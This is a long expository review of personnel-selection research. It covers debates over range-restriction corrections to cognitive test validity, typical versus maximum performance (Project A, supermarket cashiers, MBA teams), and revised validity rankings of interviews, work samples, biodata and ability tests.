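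Ones and Viswesvaran consider the principle of conservative estimation bad statistics because "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates". They have a point if the aim is the most accurate figure. An employer who wants to avoid overselling a test may still prefer a figure that errs on the low side, as long as nobody mistakes it for the best estimate.

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argue that the conditions for severe restriction are realistic. They say the overall basis for hiring could plausibly correlate as highly as 0.90 with the test, and they point to several studies in which employers hired 30% of applicants or fewer. In the table above, these two conditions together give a ratio of 0.64, so Hunter's 0.67 would not be unusual. They add that the correction method used in 2022 made restriction look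 milder than it was.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that such settings exist but are unlikely to make up most of the studies. They say they do not oppose correction in general and would correct whenever the necessary information is available. It usually isn't, because most concurrent studies do not record how the employer chose its workers. For the same reason, nobody can simply count how often Oh, Le and Roth's conditions held.

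Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select on ability even when they don't use cognitive tests. They ask for educational qualifications, which partly reflect ability, and hold interviews, in which brighter candidates tend to do better. People also tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. He therefore regards the refusal to correct for range restriction as a subjective choice that happened to lower the estimate.

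This argument is stronger than it may seem from the 0.50 row of the table, because a combination of filters can correlate more strongly with the test than each filter does alone. If two filters each correlate 0.50 with the test and are uncorrelated with each other, their equally weighted sum correlates 0.71 with it. Real filters overlap, so the combined correlation would usually be lower than 0.71, but it could well exceed 0.50.

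However, some of Kulikowski's filters operate before anyone applies. If only graduates apply for a post, the applicants are already more alike than the general population. Correcting for that filter would show how well the test works across the workforce, but the employer will test only applicants and needs to know how well it works among them.

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, accept this distinction. They think Hunter's correction could be right for the battery's original purpose, where the "applicants" were unemployed people who might take almost any job, but they concede that validity may be lower in an ordinary company. They also doubt Kulikowski's idea that people sort themselves by ability, because most people judge their own ability poorly. Only 4% of the battery's studies concerned jobs that required a degree. Cucina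 and Hayes conclude that nobody has a solid explanation for the 0.67, but they do not think this makes it wrong.

They also cite a 1980 meta-analysis of clerical jobs that directly tested whether predictive and concurrent studies differ. The average observed validity was 0.23 in the predictive studies and 0.21 in the concurrent ones. If the predictive samples had been much more restricted, their correlations should have been clearly lower, but they were slightly higher.

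Sackett, Berry and colleagues respond in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023) that "predictive" covers both studies where the employer hires on the test and studies where researchers test applicants but keep the scores from the employer. They admit to having used the word loosely themselves. Only hiring on the test severely restricts the range of scores, and the 1980 analysis did not separate the two kinds of study. A 1984 meta-analysis by Neal Schmitt and colleagues did separate them, and found an average observed validity for cognitive tests of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test, and 0.26 in those where the employer had. This is the order expected from the 2022 argument, although the three groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

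The reply also answers the challenge to look at real standard deviations. A newer set of studies with the same test battery covers about 38,000 people, roughly as many as Hunter's. Sackett and colleagues applied Hunter's pooling method to these studies and reduced the estimated spread among applicants by the 10% from the 1994 study. The result was only 6% larger than the spread among workers, which gives a worker-to-applicant ratio of about 0.94. Salgado and Moscoso had meanwhile returned to the original technical reports behind Hunter's data and found a ratio of 0.77 for the same combination of tests, which becomes 0.86 with the same 10% reduction.

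Ones and Viswesvaran say they too would accept a 10% reduction as better than no correction. That reduction lowers Hunter's figure to 0.74. This brings the two sides closer than the headline figures suggest, as the original example shows.

| Ratio of workers' to applicants' spread | Where it comes from | What 0.25 becomes, at a reliability of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No correction, as in the 0.31 estimate | 0.32 |
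| 0.94 | Newer studies, less 10% | 0.34 |
| 0.86 | Salgado and Moscoso, less 10% | 0.37 |
| 0.74 | Hunter, less 10% | 0.42 |
| 0.67 | Hunter | 0.45 |

With Thorndike's formula, validity estimates still range from about 0.34 to about 0.42. The newer data and the re-examined reports both support the lower part of that range. Even Salgado and Moscoso, who firmly support cognitive testing, conclude that Hunter overestimated validity for job performance by about 10%.

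The 2006 method produces a much wider gap. Ones and Viswesvaran recommend its figures, which appear in the last column below. The column for reliability alone shows the observed figures divided by the square root of 0.60.

| Type of job | Observed | Corrected for reliability only | Thorndike's range correction added | 2006 range correction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
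| Technician and skilled | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Oh and Le go further and defend an estimate of 0.88 for highly complex jobs, which started as an observed correlation of 0.23. They say that critics who find this unrealistic are relying on intuition, and that an input isn't wrong just because it is old or low. But a correlation of 0.88 would leave very little for motivation to explain, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues found motivation about as important as ability for performance in actual jobs. The 2006 method also starts from the same disputed ratio, Hunter's 0.67, so any error in it carries over into these figures.

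Kulikowski also objects that comparing 0.51 with 0.31 is unfair, because Schmidt and Hunter's figure applied to jobs of medium complexity, while the 2022 figure mixes all levels. The table shows that complexity matters, and the pattern appears in the observed correlations, so the corrections can't have produced it. But complexity explains only a small part of the gap. Technician and skilled jobs, the nearest match for medium complexity, come out at 0.34 instead of 0.31 with the reliability correction alone. Nearly all of the remaining difference from 0.51 comes from range restriction.

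Job complexity matters more to an employer with a particular job to fill. Sackett and colleagues report an average validity of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.14 across settings, so validity falls between 0.13 and 0.49 in about eight settings out of ten. Companies hiring engineers and companies hiring packers should therefore not all plan on 0.31.

### Why are recent results lower?

The meta-analysis of this century's studies combines 153 samples totaling 40,740 people. The average observed correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.16. The older figure of 0.31 corresponds to an observed correlation of about 0.24 at a reliability of 0.60, so the observed correlation has fallen by about a third.

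None of the corrections discussed so far can bring the estimate back to 0.51. *A Contemporary Look* corrects for reliability and, in the predictive studies only, for range restriction, which gives the 0.22. Applying Hunter's reliability of 0.60 and his ratio of 0.67 to every study would raise an observed 0.16 only to 0.30. For Thorndike's formula to give 0.51, the standard deviation of workers' scores would have to be about 0.36 times that of applicants' scores. An employer could produce that ratio only by hiring fewer than one in ten applicants, based on the test alone.

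Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that the collection of studies is unrepresentative. By 2000 most specialists agreed that cognitive tests worked, so another study confirming it would have interested few journals. Researchers had more reason to publish a surprising failure, or a study showing that a new measure improved on the predictions of a cognitive test alone, and a new measure looks better when the cognitive test predicts poorly.

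Sackett, a coauthor of the recent meta-analysis, says that several people raised the same worry as Ones and Viswesvaran when the team presented it at a conference in 2022. The team then added more studies and asked practitioners for unpublished ones. Validity did not differ between studies that found a new measure useful, studies that found it useless, and studies that did not examine its usefulness. The practitioners' unpublished results also did not differ from the published ones. Sackett and colleagues called these checks preliminary, but they address the specific bias that Ones and Viswesvaran had proposed. The estimate changed only from 0.23 in the conference version to 0.22 in the final one.

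If the decline is real, work or workers have probably changed. The researchers behind the recent figure suggested that manufacturing jobs, which dominated the old data, have become less common, and that more people now work in teams. Employers who once judged machine operators on the quantity and quality of their output may now also judge employees on whether they help colleagues and get along with them, which cognitive tests predict less well.

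The loss of manufacturing jobs is the weaker half of this explanation. Many of those jobs were semiskilled, and the table above shows that cognitive tests predict performance less well in semiskilled jobs than in technical or professional ones, so losing them should have raised the average. Critics make the same point about the whole economy. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that technology and the demand for knowledge have made work more complex, and Cucina and Hayes call it a paradox that validity should fall while complexity rises.

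Sackett and colleagues reply that jobs can become more demanding both mentally and socially. This could lower the correlation between ability and rated performance. In an invented example, supervisors at first rate only technical work, and ability correlates 0.40 with it. The work then becomes more complex, and the correlation rises to 0.50. But supervisors also start to give equal weight to teamwork, which is unrelated to ability or technical skill. The correlation between ability and the overall rating therefore falls to 0.35 (0.50 divided by the square root of 2), although ability now matters more for the technical work.

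This explanation would resolve the paradox, but that doesn't show that it is true. To test it, researchers would need to know what supervisors had in mind when they gave overall ratings in 1965, and what they have in mind today, but many studies don't even list the items on the rating form.

In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods, using the old test battery and the Wonderlic, a brief commercial test of general mental ability. They also measured the spread of applicants' Wonderlic scores within each occupation and found that applicants had become more alike over time. They attribute this to rising education, which they say was driven by the demands of the knowledge economy and by employers' use of degrees as a stand-in for ability. The education system then does much of the sorting before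 anyone applies, which leaves fewer differences for a test to detect.

Steel and Fariborzi estimate that range restriction corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases. This supports Sackett's advice to employers, who would exaggerate a test's usefulness if they corrected for differences in ability that no longer exist among their applicants. It also supports Kulikowski's view that employers select on ability through other means. Ability might matter as much as ever for doing the work, even though its correlation with performance in any one applicant pool has shrunk. Steel and Fariborzi think degrees are an incredibly inefficient way to assess ability, since a degree takes years and a test takes minutes. If an employer dropped its degree requirement, the test might become more useful.

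### Which performance?

The dispute over range restriction is statistical, and better data could settle it. Sackett and colleagues suggest that when a company tests its current staff for a concurrent study, it also give the test to a group of applicants, without using their scores in hiring. The standard deviations for staff and applicants would then come from the same job at the same time.

Cucina and Hayes object mainly to measuring job performance by supervisors' ratings, which may miss much of what workers know and can do. Even perfect data on applicants would not resolve this objection. They cite a 2003 meta-analysis by Hayes and two other researchers, in which reasoning tests had corrected validities between 0.17 and 0.31 against supervisors' ratings, depending on the kind of reasoning. They say this is similar to Sackett's results. In the same meta-analysis, supervisors' ratings correlated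 only 0.20, before correction, with scores on simulations of the work. Cognitive tests predict scores on such simulations considerably better than they predict ratings.

To show where relying on ratings leads, Cucina and Hayes cite a study of 14,892 people in which reasoning ability had an operational validity of 0.27 for hitting a stationary target with a handgun. If ability predicts overall job performance at only 0.22 or 0.23, then it predicts aiming a pistol better than doing a job that involves planning and judgement, which they think is absurd. It is less absurd given that hits on a target can be counted without a supervisor's opinion, while a rating may cover punctuality and good manners as well as judgement. The two figures concern different kinds of success, and neither shows how much reasoning the job needs.

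Sackett and colleagues accept that ratings have faults and that their conclusions apply only to ratings of overall performance. They recommend that employers choose tests to suit the outcome they care about, and expect ability to remain important for learning and for specific technical tasks. But they point out that ratings make up most of the evidence on hiring methods, including the evidence behind the older figure of 0.51, so a critic who rejects ratings cannot use that figure instead.

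Six of the critics, Kulikowski, Cucina, Hayes, Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* together in 2025. They affirm the evidence for using the tests in hiring and extend the defence to admissions, where the aim is to predict success in study. Sackett and colleagues have not called for an end to cognitive testing. They described ability as the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, but noted that nobody had yet re-examined the training figures for the same overcorrection.

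The figures 0.22 and 0.31 also may not show how well cognitive tests predict typical performance, because they are based on supervisors' ratings, and supervisors' ratings of the supermarket cashiers leaned towards maximum performance.

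## Do cognitive tests predict what workers can do better than what they usually do?

If effort affects people's results less when someone is watching, a cognitive test should predict performance in a short observed trial better than it predicts everyday work. Much of the evidence comes from the American armed forces, where examiners in the 1980s watched thousands of service members do parts of their jobs.

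The US armed forces use the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of ten written tests on subjects such as vocabulary, arithmetic and electronics, to screen recruits and assign them to occupations. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), they had traditionally checked the battery against grades in military training. These grades were available and reasonably reliable, but they came mainly from written tests, and a recruit who can answer questions about a machine gun may still handle one poorly. The forces therefore developed ways to measure job performance directly.

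The Army's part of this work was called Project A. In its later stage, the Army tested 49,000 recruits in 21 occupations and followed up 11,000 of them during their first tour of duty, according to Campbell and Zook's *Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel*.

### Fixing a radio in front of an examiner

The Army's hands-on performance tests worked much like a driving test. A soldier carried out a set task, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer marked on a checklist whether the soldier did each step correctly. The observer did not have to judge the soldier's overall ability. The armed forces judged cheaper measures, such as written tests of job knowledge, against the hands-on scores.

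Sackett and colleagues consider these scores a good example of maximum performance. They accept that a few soldiers might do badly on purpose, but expect most to give their best effort while someone watches them for a short time. They therefore expect ability to predict these scores better than it predicts everyday performance.

The Project A results appear to strongly support the view that cognitive tests predict what workers can do better than what they usually do. Cucina and Hayes report that general mental ability correlated 0.63 with core technical proficiency, which covers the tasks of a soldier's own occupation, and 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, which covers tasks common to all soldiers. It correlated only 0.15 with a factor drawn from ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers. All three figures are corrected for range restriction, but the contrast doesn't depend on the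 correction, since the first two are still 0.43 and 0.47 without it.

However, both high validities are for criteria that combined hands-on scores with ratings and with written tests of what soldiers knew about their training and their jobs. The National Research Council warns that a written knowledge test shares its format with the aptitude battery. A soldier who reads slowly may lose marks on both, which raises the correlation between them even if the job requires little reading.

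The low figure, 0.15, is a poor estimate of how well ability predicts a soldier's everyday work. The researchers called the ratings criterion a method factor, which is what a group of scores have in common because they were collected in the same way. A method factor can reflect raters' habits, such as generosity, as well as differences between soldiers.

Better comparisons show a smaller gap. In 2023, Cucina and four other researchers pooled hands-on results from four branches of the military. The operational validity was 0.44 for the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which combines mathematical and verbal tests, and 0.55 for the aptitude scores that combine several cognitive tests.

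A separate set of studies, compiled by John Hunter in 1983, allows a direct comparison of hands-on tests with ratings. Using his data, Cucina and Hayes calculated that cognitive tests had an average validity of 0.49 for predicting hands-on test scores, from 11 studies with 3,281 people, and 0.27 for predicting supervisors' ratings, from 12 studies with 3,605 people. If scores and ratings follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the cognitive test has a 66% chance of being in the top half on the hands-on test and a 59% chance of being in the top half in the ratings.

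Both of Hunter's averages include a correction for unreliability in the performance measure, so random disagreement between supervisors should not explain the gap. Civilian studies show a similar gap. In the 2003 meta-analysis by Hayes and two other researchers, four kinds of reasoning test had corrected validities of 0.43 to 0.62 for simulations of the work, which were about double or more their validities for supervisors' ratings.

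### Two changes at once

Cognitive tests predict scores on hands-on tests better than they predict performance ratings, but this gap does not show that ability matters less in everyday work. Moving from hands-on tests to ratings changes both the working conditions, from a short observed trial to months of ordinary duty, and the measuring instrument, from a checklist of steps to another person's opinion. The table shows where the main studies fit.

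| Measuring instrument | Short, observed work | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist or count | Soldiers' hands-on tests, cashiers' timed trials | Cashiers' till records |
| Another person's rating | MBA students' ratings for a project week | Soldiers' ratings, MBA students' ratings for a whole term |

To isolate the effect of the condition, researchers have to compare two cells in the same row. In Project A and Hunter's data, the comparison is between the top left cell and the bottom right one, which differ in both row and condition, so either change could have produced the difference in results.

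The type of test alone can make a large difference to scores. In nine Army occupations, scores on hands-on tests correlated between 0.35 and 0.57 with scores on written tests of job knowledge, according to the National Research Council. The Air Force had specialists carry out some tasks and explain in an interview how they would do others. Scores on the two parts correlated 0.81 for air traffic controllers but only 0.54 for jet engine mechanics. People presumably tried hard on both measures in each comparison, since both were tests. The results still differed, partly because of measurement error and partly because knowing how to do a task is different from doing it.

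Ratings agreed with hands-on scores even less, with correlations in the same nine Army occupations ranging from 0.18, for vehicle and generator mechanics, to 0.28. This may be because soldiers behave differently when no examiner is present, or because ratings measure performance less accurately. These figures can't separate the two explanations.

Cucina and Hayes favour the second explanation because they think ratings miss job knowledge, which is closely tied to ability. In Hunter's data, ability correlated 0.50 on average with tests of job knowledge. A supervisor who has never seen a soldier treat a casualty has little basis for judging whether the soldier could do it. If the rating leaves out such knowledge, ability will predict the rating poorly, however much ability helps in everyday work.

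But the hands-on tests also miss qualities that the armed forces value. The National Research Council suggests that ratings may capture effort, leadership, personal discipline and fitness. A test of radio repair, for example, would not show that a soldier turns up late every morning. Ratings are not a pure measure of typical performance either, since the supermarket supervisors' ratings reflected maximum speed more than typical speed.

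How well a test predicts performance depends on the task, even when the condition and the instrument stay the same. Marine Corps riflemen took hands-on tests in more than a dozen areas. The council reports that their general aptitude scores from the battery had a correlation of 0.51 with finding a route across country, 0.30 with communications, 0.13 with firing a rifle and 0.02 with throwing hand grenades.

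Some of those differences reflect noise. Navigation scores were fairly consistent when the marines were retested, with a reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.45 for shooting and 0.25 for grenades. Correcting for reliability raises the correlation to about 0.60 for navigation but only to 0.19 for shooting, so most of the difference between those two tasks remains. Both were short trials with an examiner, but navigation requires more thinking.

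The Marine Corps gave live rifle fire a quarter of the weight in the total score. If it had given navigation that weight instead, the aptitude battery would have appeared to predict "hands-on performance" better. The council does not object to the weights, which came from job experts, but a validity figure for hands-on tests always depends on what the examiners asked people to do.

### Did the soldiers try their hardest?

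Cucina and Hayes also dispute that hands-on tests measure maximum performance. Researchers often tell participants that the results are only for research, so a soldier whose promotion doesn't depend on the test may see little reason to make a special effort, even with an observer present. The 1988 definition requires people to accept the instruction to do their best, and an examiner can't guarantee that they will.

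Their other evidence is that personality predicted the Project A results. Measures of temperament and personality correlated 0.26 with core technical proficiency and 0.25 with general soldiering, but 0.18 with the ratings factor. Personality therefore mattered slightly more for the technical criteria than for ratings, whereas one would expect the opposite if the observer's presence had made everyone try equally hard.

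This objection is fair but weaker than it seems. A diligent soldier may have practised more in the months before the test and so know the radio better. Personality would then predict the score even if everyone tried equally hard on the day. The technical criteria also included ratings and written tests, so the correlations don't show how much personality affected the hands-on scores. And ability predicted core technical proficiency much better than personality did, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.26, while the two predicted the ratings factor about equally well.

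Sackett and colleagues' view that most soldiers gave their best is plausible, but it rests on how they expect people to behave when observed. Measuring effort during the tests would provide better evidence. Klehe and Latham note that most studies of typical and maximum performance never checked whether people felt evaluated or tried harder.

### The same people in both conditions

A better test of the theory gives people a cognitive test and then measures both their maximum and their typical performance. DuBois and colleagues did this with supermarket cashiers in 1993. Cashiers suit the question because researchers can count the items they scan in both conditions. Van Iddekinge and colleagues cite the study, along with Beus and Whitman's meta-analysis, as evidence that ability predicts maximum performance better than typical performance. But Klehe and Latham point out that DuBois and colleagues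 used only tests of what people can do, so the study could not show whether a measure of motivation would predict typical performance better than maximum performance.

In *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance*, Witt and Spitzmüller (2007) studied 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees. General mental ability was related to maximum performance but not to typical performance. Taken literally, this would mean that employers can't use cognitive tests to predict everyday work performance.

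The samples are too small for such a strong conclusion. With 96 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant, and with 181 people about 0.15. The average observed correlation between ability and job performance in studies from this century is 0.16. Ability could therefore have predicted the programmers' everyday work about as well as it does in most jobs, and the study could have missed it. Klehe and Latham also list the study among those that measured maximum and typical performance on different constructs, so the comparison again changed the construct as well as the condition.

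Klehe and Latham's own study of MBA students avoids this problem, because classmates rated the same 13 teamwork behaviours in both conditions. The students knew that the ratings of their five-day project would count towards their grade, but did not know during the term that their regular study group would also rate them on the whole term.

The researchers compared five predictors. They used the students' GMAT scores to measure general mental ability and a multiple-choice test to measure knowledge of teamwork. In a test of practical intelligence, students rated ways of handling situations in the programme. The other two predictors were the interviews about past and future situations, which measured motivation.

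| Predictor | Typical performance (term) | Maximum performance (project) |
|---|---|---|
| GMAT | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Practical intelligence | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Knowledge of teamwork | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Interview on future intentions | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Interview on past decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The tests of practical intelligence and teamwork knowledge predicted performance on the project better than performance over the term, and the reverse was true of the interviews. More reliable ratings in one condition can't explain this pattern, because they would have raised all the correlations in that condition. When Klehe and Latham combined the two kinds of tests into a measure of ability and the interviews into a measure of motivation, ability had a weight of 0.65 in predicting maximum performance. For typical performance, ability had a weight of 0.29 and motivation 0.33.

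But the GMAT, the study's only test of general mental ability, predicted typical performance better than maximum performance (0.20 versus 0.12). The difference could easily be chance in a group of this size, and the business school had used the GMAT in admissions, which narrows the range of scores. Measures of job-specific knowledge and skills did predict maximum performance better. Similarly, Klehe and Anderson's product-knowledge test predicted watched performance better than unwatched performance. In Campbell's theory, general ability affects performance through such knowledge and skills, so a test of general ability may show a weaker pattern.

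The two conditions were also quite similar. Klehe and Latham asked the students how often they had felt evaluated, done their best and stayed focused. On a scale from 0 to 4, their answers averaged 3.16 for the project and 2.90 for the term. Their teamwork ratings rose only from 3.20 to 3.37, and five days of being rated did not significantly reduce the spread of those ratings. A stronger contrast between the conditions might have produced a larger difference between the predictors.

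Klehe and Latham suggest using structured interviews to hire for jobs where typical performance matters, and tests of task knowledge for work such as firefighting, where people must perform at their maximum. Sackett and colleagues add that the choice depends on the employer as well as the job. An organization whose training, leadership and culture already keep daily work close to people's best can reasonably select for maximum performance. An organization without that support has more reason to select for typical performance, and would give cognitive ability less weight.

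### Ability and motivation in 55 samples

Van Iddekinge and colleagues collected 55 samples, totaling 11,283 people, with measures of each person's ability, motivation and performance. They then split the explained variation in performance between ability and motivation. The correlations below are corrected for range restriction and for measurement error in both the predictor and the criterion, so they are somewhat higher than operational validities.

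| Studies | Ability's share | Motivation's share | Correlation of ability with performance | Correlation of motivation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 83% | 17% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Laboratory tasks | 71% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Actual jobs | 50% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Objective measures of performance | 78% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Subjective measures of performance | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.31 |

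Van Iddekinge and colleagues see the first three rows as support for the distinction between maximum and typical performance. Laboratory experiments are short, and new employees in training usually want to do well, so both settings are closer to maximum conditions than a year on the job.

The last two rows suggest another explanation, because the setting and the type of measure changed together. Researchers mostly used ratings to measure performance in actual jobs and objective scores to measure it in laboratories. Comparisons of hands-on tests with supervisors' ratings also change both at once.

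Van Iddekinge and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the setting from that of the type of performance measure, using a regression that estimates each while holding the other constant. Ability correlated more strongly with performance when the measure was objective, whatever the setting. The standardized effect of using an objective measure was 0.52, while the effects of the setting were close to zero, at −0.08 and −0.02. These results don't support the idea that ability matters more in training and laboratories because people there try harder, but a modest effect of the setting can't be ruled out with 55 samples in which setting and measure overlap so much.

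The results for motivation also don't fully fit the theory, which predicts that motivation matters less under maximum conditions. It did matter less in training, but in the regression it correlated more strongly with performance in laboratories than in the other two settings. This may be because the laboratory studies more often measured effort on the task itself, such as time spent on it. Such measures correlated 0.37 with performance across the whole collection, compared with 0.23 for general traits such as the need for achievement.

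Van Iddekinge and colleagues excluded work samples and job knowledge tests as measures of job performance, reasoning that neither shows what people do on the job. Their correlation of 0.31 for actual jobs therefore comes mostly from ratings, and it may understate how well ability predicts everyday output that an employer can count, such as the items a cashier scans in a month.

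## Do samples of the job forecast better than tests of general ability?

The Army used hands-on tests to measure how well soldiers did a job they already had. Employers can also give such tests to applicants to predict how well they would do the job. In 1968 Paul Wernimont and John Campbell, who later set out the three determinants of performance, argued that employers should do this more often. They distinguished signs, which are measures of an underlying trait that ought to matter for the job, from samples, which are pieces of the job itself.

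Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, describes a 1972 study by James Campion in which maintenance mechanics at a food processing company took a work sample test and several written tests, including the Wonderlic, a brief test of general mental ability. The work sample consisted of four repair jobs that Campion had broken down into steps, including taking apart and repairing a gearbox and aligning a motor. Scores on the work sample correlated significantly with supervisors' ratings of the mechanics' accuracy, use of tools and overall mechanical ability, but scores on the written tests did not. A study at one company can easily miss a weak correlation, so the written tests may still have had some predictive value.

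Wernimont and Campbell started from the idea that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. They advised employers to look through an applicant's work history for examples of what the job requires, and to give a work-sample test if they found none. Similarly, AI developers can forecast an agent run from either a reasoning test or a short piece of the same kind of work.

### Why a sample might do better, and when it doesn't

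Smith lists several possible reasons for the success of work samples. A real task may require several abilities at once, in a combination that separate tests of each ability would miss. It also reveals working habits, such as whether a mechanic checks the alignment before tightening the bolts. Applicants may try harder because they can see how the test relates to the job.

A work sample may mainly identify people with experience. That isn't a problem for an employer who needs a mechanic immediately, but one who plans to keep people for ten years might do better with a less experienced applicant who learns faster.

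Samples also sometimes fail completely. In 1971 Inskeep tried three tests for sewing machine operators in a shirt factory. They aligned pieces of cloth and clipped them to a sliding board, threaded ten needles, and sewed a set pattern on a slowed-down production machine. The scores were completion times, so a useful test should have had a clearly negative correlation with piecework earnings. The correlations were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08.

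Smith finds this surprising, because the tests were almost identical to parts of the job, and suspects that earnings were a poor criterion. The difference between maximum and typical performance could also explain it. The tests timed one short effort, while piecework earnings, like the supermarket cashiers' monthly speeds, reflect weeks of ordinary shifts.

Some very high correlations mean less than they seem to. Robertson and Kandola reviewed 60 work sample tests in 1982 and found a median correlation of 0.75 between decision-making exercises and later performance in an assessment centre, where candidates do more exercises of the same sort. They warned that such a figure is closer to a measure of reliability than of validity. Agreement between two similar tests doesn't establish that either predicts performance on the job.

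### The ranking before and after 2022

Psychologists rank predictors by average validity. The 1998 figures below are from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, and the revised figures are from Sackett's team. The last column gives the range of validities in the middle 80% of settings.

| Predictor | 1998 | Revised | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
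| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, usually based on an analysis of the job, and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. Biodata are questions about an applicant's background. They are "empirically keyed" if researchers score each answer by how well it predicted performance in an earlier group of workers.

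Of these five predictors, work samples ranked first in 1998, and general mental ability tied for second with structured interviews. In the revised ranking, ability is last of the five. Sackett and colleagues report that ability drops to twelfth in the full list if researchers use the lower estimate of 0.23, which comes from the first analysis of this century's studies.

The estimate for ability fell because Sackett's team rejected the old correction for range restriction, but the estimate for work samples fell because the team replaced a 1974 review with a newer meta-analysis of 54 studies (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, 2021). The average observed correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for reliability.

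The 1998 comparison also gave ability tests an advantage unrelated to how well they predict job performance. Schmidt and Hunter corrected the ability figure for range restriction, but note that they could not correct the figures for work samples and job knowledge tests. Critics who want to restore a correction for ability would have to consider one for these other measures too.

Sackett and colleagues think the new ranking supports samples over signs, because the predictors at the top are specific to the job. The support is weaker than the ranking suggests. Work samples, the purest samples in the table, are only 0.02 ahead of ability tests. Biodata are hard to classify, since an answer about a school hobby can earn points without resembling any part of the job. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) also distinguishes methods from constructs. An interview is a method,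 and its questions can be about past repairs, plans for the future or a puzzle that mainly tests reasoning.

Job knowledge tests provide a cleaner comparison because the method stays much the same and only the test's match with the job changes. One meta-analysis found an average observed validity of 0.22 in 164 studies of knowledge tests. Some of those tests had little to do with the job, such as tests of mechanical aptitude for stenographers. In the 59 studies where the test was specific to the job, the average was 0.31.

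The idea that work samples can predict better than tests of general ability also predates the new corrections. Smith reports that Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) found higher validities for work samples and assessment centres than for tests of general mental ability, using studies published between 1964 and 1982. But *The Predictive Validity of a Work Sample* (1977), a laboratory study, found that a work sample and two written tests predicted performance about equally well.

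### What the average hides

Structured interviews have the highest average validity (0.42), but also the widest range in the table. Their validity is below 0.18 in a tenth of settings and above 0.66 in another tenth, so an employer who introduces them can't assume they will match the average.

The ranges in the table estimate the variation between settings that remains after researchers have allowed for chance. Schmidt and Hunter correctly pointed out in 1998 that chance alone would scatter the results, because a typical validity study had only 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation were 0.25 everywhere, studies of 55 people would mostly produce figures between 0 and 0.50. They concluded, however, that real differences between settings were usually small and might not exist at all, and their ranking gave only averages.

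These ranges make the ranking a poor guide to any single case. Suppose that validities follow a bell curve across settings, and that how well one method predicts in a setting is unrelated to how well another does there. A structured interview would then predict better than an ability test in about 68% of settings, and a work sample would do so in 55%.

Interviews vary partly because people use the word "structured" loosely. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, cite a count of up to 18 features that can make an interview structured, of which the average interview uses six. Two employers may both report using structured interviews even if one scores each answer on a detailed scale and the other gives a general mark at the end.

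The wording of interview questions also matters. Huffcutt and Murphy discuss asking applicants to describe a time when they had to deal with an angry client. One applicant may recall a personal triumph and another a routine case, so the interviewer compares one person's maximum performance with another's typical performance. They recommend deciding in advance which kind of performance to ask about. To learn about maximum performance, for example, the interviewer could ask for a time when the applicant was particularly effective.

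Interviews also reward people who talk well. That is useful when hiring a sales representative, but a lively applicant for a tax accounting job may beat a reserved one who knows more about tax.

Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look for studies of similar jobs and to consider the lower end of the range as well as the average. A cautious employer might prefer biodata to interviews because, although the average for biodata is slightly lower, the lower end of the range is much higher, at 0.26. They also mention differences in what supervisors' ratings cover and in how carefully employers design their tests, the second of which an employer can influence.

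(Newer data may change the ranking again. Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024) reports on a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people in which interviews explained 9% of the variation in job performance. That is a correlation of 0.30, between the revised figures of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.)

### Combining predictors

Employers can usually use more than one predictor. How much a second one adds depends on its own validity and how much it overlaps with the first. In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, adding a work sample to an ability test raised validity from 0.51 to 0.63. Adding an integrity test, which is meant to identify people likely to steal or cause trouble, raised it to 0.65. The integrity test added more despite its lower validity (0.41 against 0.54) because it was uncorrelated with ability, while work samples correlated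 0.38 with ability.

Sackett and colleagues combined six predictors: ability, structured interviews, biodata, integrity tests, tests of conscientiousness, and situational judgement tests, which ask applicants how to handle problems at work. They then removed ability to see how much validity would fall.

| Validity estimates used | All six predictors | Without ability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
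| Revised | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

Dropping ability from the six predictors cuts the share of variation in performance they explain from 44% to 21% on the old figures, but only from 37% to 31% on the revised ones. The validity of all six combined has fallen little, even though the estimate for ability alone has dropped by 0.20.

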